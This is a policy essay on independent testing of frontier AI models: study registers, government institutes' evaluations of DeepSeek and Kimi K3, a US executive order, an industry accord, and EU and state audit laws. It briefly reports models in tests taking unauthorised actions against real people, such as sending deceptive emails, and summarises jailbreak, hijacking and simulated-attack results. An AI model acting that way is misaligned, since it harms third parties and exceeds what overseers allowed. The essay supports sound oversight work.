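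That body could also keep a public register of commissioned studies. The developer and assessor would add an entry when they signed their agreement, giving their names, the study's subject, the model's name or code name, and the date results were due. Readers would then know when a result was missing, so a developer would have much less to gain from withholding it.

A register could also discourage developers from stopping after one good result, the problem Herresthal identified. If a developer registered three studies at the start but ran only one, readers would notice.

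Two papers from 2026 contain parts of this idea. *Evaluation Cards* asks whether the makers of a test publicly registered its design before building it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that high-risk AI organisations register their research plans with an authority. But the authority would screen the plans for forbidden research and wouldn't necessarily tell the public which risk studies went unreported. The antidepressant trials show why the public also needs to see the list of registered studies.

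Someone would have to compare the reports with the plans, as Goldacre and colleagues did. This took them one to seven hours per trial, so a small staff could cover every commissioned study of a major AI release. The staff should also be able to attach their findings to the register entry, so that a correction doesn't depend on the goodwill of the developer or a journal.

Developers might not register their studies voluntarily, but outside assessors have some leverage. Registration of drug trials spread partly because major medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. Few organisations can do serious outside assessments of AI models, and developers want those organisations' names on the results. If these assessors agreed to take only registered work, a developer would have to register its studies or explain why none of the assessors had taken part.

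## Testing run or required by governments

Outside assessors can refuse to take part in unregistered studies, but a developer can still release its model without their assessment. Governments have more power, because they can test models with public money or make outside assessment compulsory. Britain and the United States have mostly tested models with the developer's permission rather than by compulsion, and neither makes a release depend on the result.

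### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has been building its testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and those with Google, Microsoft, and xAI from May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

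A public institute doesn't need a developer's fees, so it has less reason to be lenient. It can also choose which risks to study. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had concentrated on the risks with the greatest potential for harm and on areas where government has special expertise. Officials may know things about hostile states and criminals that a private assessor can't learn, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

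Both institutes still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Such tests carry risks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing UK AISI, that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cybersecurity tests, including sending deceptive emails. UK AISI had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

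Staff time is also limited, and UK AISI has described a system of tiers for allocating it. Quick automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on tailored attacks. The most serious cases get several weeks of work by outside experts and sometimes trials with human participants.

This saves effort only if the quick tests rarely miss a dangerous model. If the quick test is only as accurate as the study in the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, it clears 120 of the 300 dangerous models, and those 120 never reach the second tier. Even if the later tiers make no mistakes, they mostly clear safe models that the quick test wrongly flagged, so the share of cleared models that are dangerous falls only from 16 per cent to 15 per cent.

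A more sensitive quick test would clear fewer dangerous models. If it flagged 90 per cent of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, only 4 per cent of the cleared models would be dangerous. But staff would have to examine 620 models closely instead of 250.

### The executive order

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order on testing before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create compulsory licensing or approval.

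The government therefore decides what is tested, but the threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model could be very good at helping to make a pathogen and still fall below it.

Nolan reports that the administration agreed the framework with leading companies in August and did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Nolan's sources said it seemed to exclude open-weight models, and even companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one. If it does exclude them, the framework omits the models that most need testing before release.

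The government has good reasons to keep the hacking test itself secret, but it could still publish which models it examined, when it examined them, and whether it raised a concern. Without that information, the public can't tell whether the government found a problem, found none, or never examined the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit that Nolan quotes, objected that a rulebook doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in" it.

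Developers can also decline to take part, or withdraw later. Short of a law, the government's best way to encourage participation may be its buying power. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies buy. A company that wants those customers would have a reason to cooperate with CAISI, although this gives the government no leverage over a developer that publishes its weights.

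Industry worried more about delay. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final American maximum of 30 days is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice sets as a minimum for most tests. Thirty days would be enough for UK AISI's first two tiers, but often not for the third.

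A month's delay hurts a company whose rivals release models every few weeks, but the harm is small compared with the permanence of an open-weight release. Many voters also seem willing to accept the delay. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers even if they slowed development, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

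### The White House accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and create a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the president calling the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

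The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies agreed to in December. Each company will hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

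The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and none of its dated commitments requires a company to publish one. The first board reviews may come before the auditors have found much. The accord could still be useful, because not having an independent audit will embarrass a company that has promised the president one. But the developer keeps most of the control that makes commissioned studies hard to trust.

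| | CAISI's agreements | Executive order | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | CAISI, mainly on national security | The government, on hacking ability | The company's own controls define it |
| Who grants access? | The developer | The developer, for up to 30 days | The developer |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The developer |
| Who publishes? | No public rule | Nobody has to, and the test is classified | Nobody has to, and reports go to the board |
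| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | The board committee considers it |

### Tests that no developer commissioned

When a model's weights are public, a government can test it without asking the developer. CAISI has done this with several Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks and ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines rather than using the company's hosted service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

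NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The main results were:

- **Ability.** The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, as GovConExec reported.
- **Cost.** GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model at 35 per cent lower average cost, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).
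- **Hijacking.** DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its user's task.
- **Jailbreaks.** With prompts designed to get around refusals, DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, and the American models with 8 per cent.
- **Politics.** On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers.

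These results matter most to businesses that want to build products on DeepSeek and need to know whether a stranger could hijack their software by hiding instructions in an email. The jailbreak result is much less useful for judging what a determined criminal could do. In a later notice, CAISI (2026) warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts. A low jailbreak score for an American open model would therefore be no more reassuring about criminal misuse.

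#### Kimi K3

The CAISI test most relevant to staged release came in July 2026. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a public benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

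The institutes also had it attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2. That comparison is a better measure of an open-weight release's marginal risk than the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models, because the American models are closed. Someone promoting the release could quote that gap instead.

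The one complete attack also matters more for open weights than it may seem, because an attacker can keep trying. If the model succeeds in a tenth of its attempts, an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, and it could plausibly be under 1 per cent or over 40 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

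The assessment was narrower than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of tests once the weights were public. Moonshot published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes had produced independent evidence in time for the release decision, but they had no power over it.

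### Whose side is the government on?

A government that tests foreign products may want them to look bad. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the 2025 results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's report compared prices and counted answers that echoed the Chinese Communist Party. An equally thorough test by the Chinese government might have measured other things. An article in Just Security, a law and policy publication, cites CAISI's five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 while arguing for "direct action to degrade China's AI developers".

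CAISI's choice of questions probably reflects American interests, but that doesn't make its measurements wrong. It has also published findings that favour Chinese models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model scored well in mathematics and science when tested in April 2026. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI would have had little reason to report a gap of only months if it just wanted to belittle Chinese AI.

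Anyone with enough computing power can also repeat CAISI's public tests on the same weights. Outsiders can't check its private tests or its tests of American models without safeguards, but they can check far more of CAISI's work than of METR's redacted report on Anthropic. The joint work with Britain also makes the results easier to trust, because the two governments, though close allies, don't always have the same interests.

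CAISI's position is more delicate when it tests American models, because the Commerce Department, which houses it, also wants American companies to sell their products abroad. CAISI has renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. A harsh finding about an American model would have less political support in Washington than one about DeepSeek.

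Politics also affected the order itself. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Trump had been due to sign a version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from former White House AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the signed order, so the calls may have changed little apart from the review period.

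A government can also change what it publishes. In an August letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI was no longer publishing some of its results on Chinese models' ability to manipulate what they tell users. Khanna (2026) also cites press reports that the administration fired a former Anthropic researcher from an AI post in April.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman whom Nolan quotes, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, so that people can see and question the oversight. That would help with secrecy but wouldn't prevent political interference, since CAISI is already civilian. Giving its director a fixed term and legally requiring it to publish its results would do more, because a minister then couldn't dismiss the director over an awkward result or suppress it.

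### What European and state law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a general rule that outsiders should test risky models. Signing it is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for developers to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. For each severe risk the code covers, signatories must have independent evaluators test the model as well as their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and they must protect confidential information.

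The code excuses a developer if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has been through the process. It also excuses a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer must also justify its choice of evaluators, or its lack of them, to the EU's AI Office.

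The second excuse is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work. But the developer writes the call for evaluators, and it could offer so little time or freedom to publish that no good evaluator applies. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms the developer offered and the reasons evaluators gave for declining. Even when the code works as intended, the developer chooses the evaluator.

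American states have started by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders were involved. If they redact anything, for example to protect trade secrets, they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without compromising what the redaction protects. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires an outside assessor, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

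Newer laws and bills deal with the assessors themselves. Kalkar and colleagues list these, among others:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Pilot in which up to five approved bodies assess AI systems whose makers volunteer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large developers' catastrophic risks, from 2028 |
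| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State approval for verification bodies, which developers need not use |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Two audits a year by bodies that CAISI licenses |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Compulsory assessment every six months by licensed bodies |

Illinois's law goes further than any other already passed, because large developers can't opt out of its yearly audits. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Accenture might struggle to meet the independence requirement, because it has a large business installing Anthropic's models. But a yearly audit can't inform every release by a company that releases several models a year. The law would suit staged release better if it also required an assessment before a developer published the weights of a model much stronger than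 its last.

### Licensed verifiers and graded audits

Several of these measures rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems. The government doesn't have to hire all the testers itself, and it can withdraw approval from an organisation that proves too lenient. Bank auditors and car inspectors work in a similar way.

Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, propose rules that would deal with many of the problems of commissioned studies. Before testing, the verifier would write down its question, methods and the evidence it needs, and record any later change. If the company refused to hand something over, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and the public would get a formal statement of the scope, result and limits.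 They also want to keep the payer separate from the evaluator, for example through a pooled fund.

The verifier could also conclude that it didn't have enough evidence. Without this option, a developer would gain by withholding anything that might lead to a failing verdict. If "not enough evidence" counted as a reason to delay the release, the developer would want the verifier to see everything relevant.

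Connecticut gives verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a certificate could help a company considerably in court. Even if every verifier is licensed, a company that can choose among five still has reason to pick the most lenient. Assigning verifiers at random would solve this problem, and it should be easier with five verifiers approved for the same task than with specialists in different risks.

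Approval doesn't increase the number of skilled evaluators either. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies they would assess. They cite a warning that these people share social circles and ideas about risk, which could lead to an intellectual "monoculture". Compulsory audits would give universities and firms a reason to train more evaluators, but Illinois has given them only until 2028. If too few evaluators are ready by then, developers may buy quick audits from people who don't know what to look for.

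Regulators could make better use of scarce staff by varying the depth of audits. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. They recommended the lowest level as a baseline and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A law could require a low level for a modest upgrade to a hosted model and a higher one for releasing a model's weights.

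Grades would also help readers, because "audit" now describes very different amounts of work. People may remember that a model was certified but not the audit's grade, so a statement that a model passed a level-one audit should explain that the auditors relied largely on what the company showed them.

Kalkar and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on catastrophe. They would have verifiers study how AI tools affect hospitals, employers and public services, and would tie each finding to a particular use, so a model may need verification for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. Verifying each use is sensible for hosted products, but it can't replace a test before an open-weight release, when nobody knows what uses people will find. Kalkar and colleagues also want any altered version of a system reassessed. No verifier could keep up with all the altered copies of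 a popular open-weight model, so the assessment before release has to cover what modification could do.

This leaves open what should happen after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill drafted by Anthropic that would allow government action only when an evaluation finds an "imminent" catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, one that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That would be too late for open weights, because the danger may be real but not yet imminent when a developer publishes them. The extra inspections in Gujarat suggest that a bad report may change little if a penalty is still several steps away. A modest automatic rule, such as delaying publication of the weights for 60 days after a serious finding, might do more than a severe penalty that officials rarely impose.

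### Researchers who test without permission

A cheaper measure is to protect people who test released models on their own initiative. They need no contract, licence or place on an approved list, so developers can't choose who does the testing. But many companies' terms of use forbid some of what safety researchers have to do, such as trying to get a model to produce harmful material. A researcher who does this could lose their account or be sued.

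The 2024 safe harbour proposal asks developers to promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for it. The EU's code already contains a version of both promises for the independent evaluators to whom signatories give access after release. Signatories agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided that the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure policy and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data or threaten anyone with their findings.

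Such a promise waives only the developer's own right to sue. It doesn't stop other people from suing or prosecutors from bringing charges. The June order tells the attorney general to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, with no exception for research. UK AISI's tests, in which models targeted real people and companies, show that a well-meaning researcher could do this by accident. A law could protect researchers who took reasonable precautions. The draft Great American AI Act would give similar protection to licensed verifiers, shielding them from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct.

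Independent researchers also can't see unreleased models or a company's internal records, so they can't replace an institute or an auditor. They are most useful when a developer hosts a model first and plans to publish its weights later. Moonshot left 11 days between those steps, and two governments used the time to find a weakness in its safeguards. With legal protection and a gap of two or three months, dozens of university groups could do the same, and their results would be public before the developer decided whether to release the weights.
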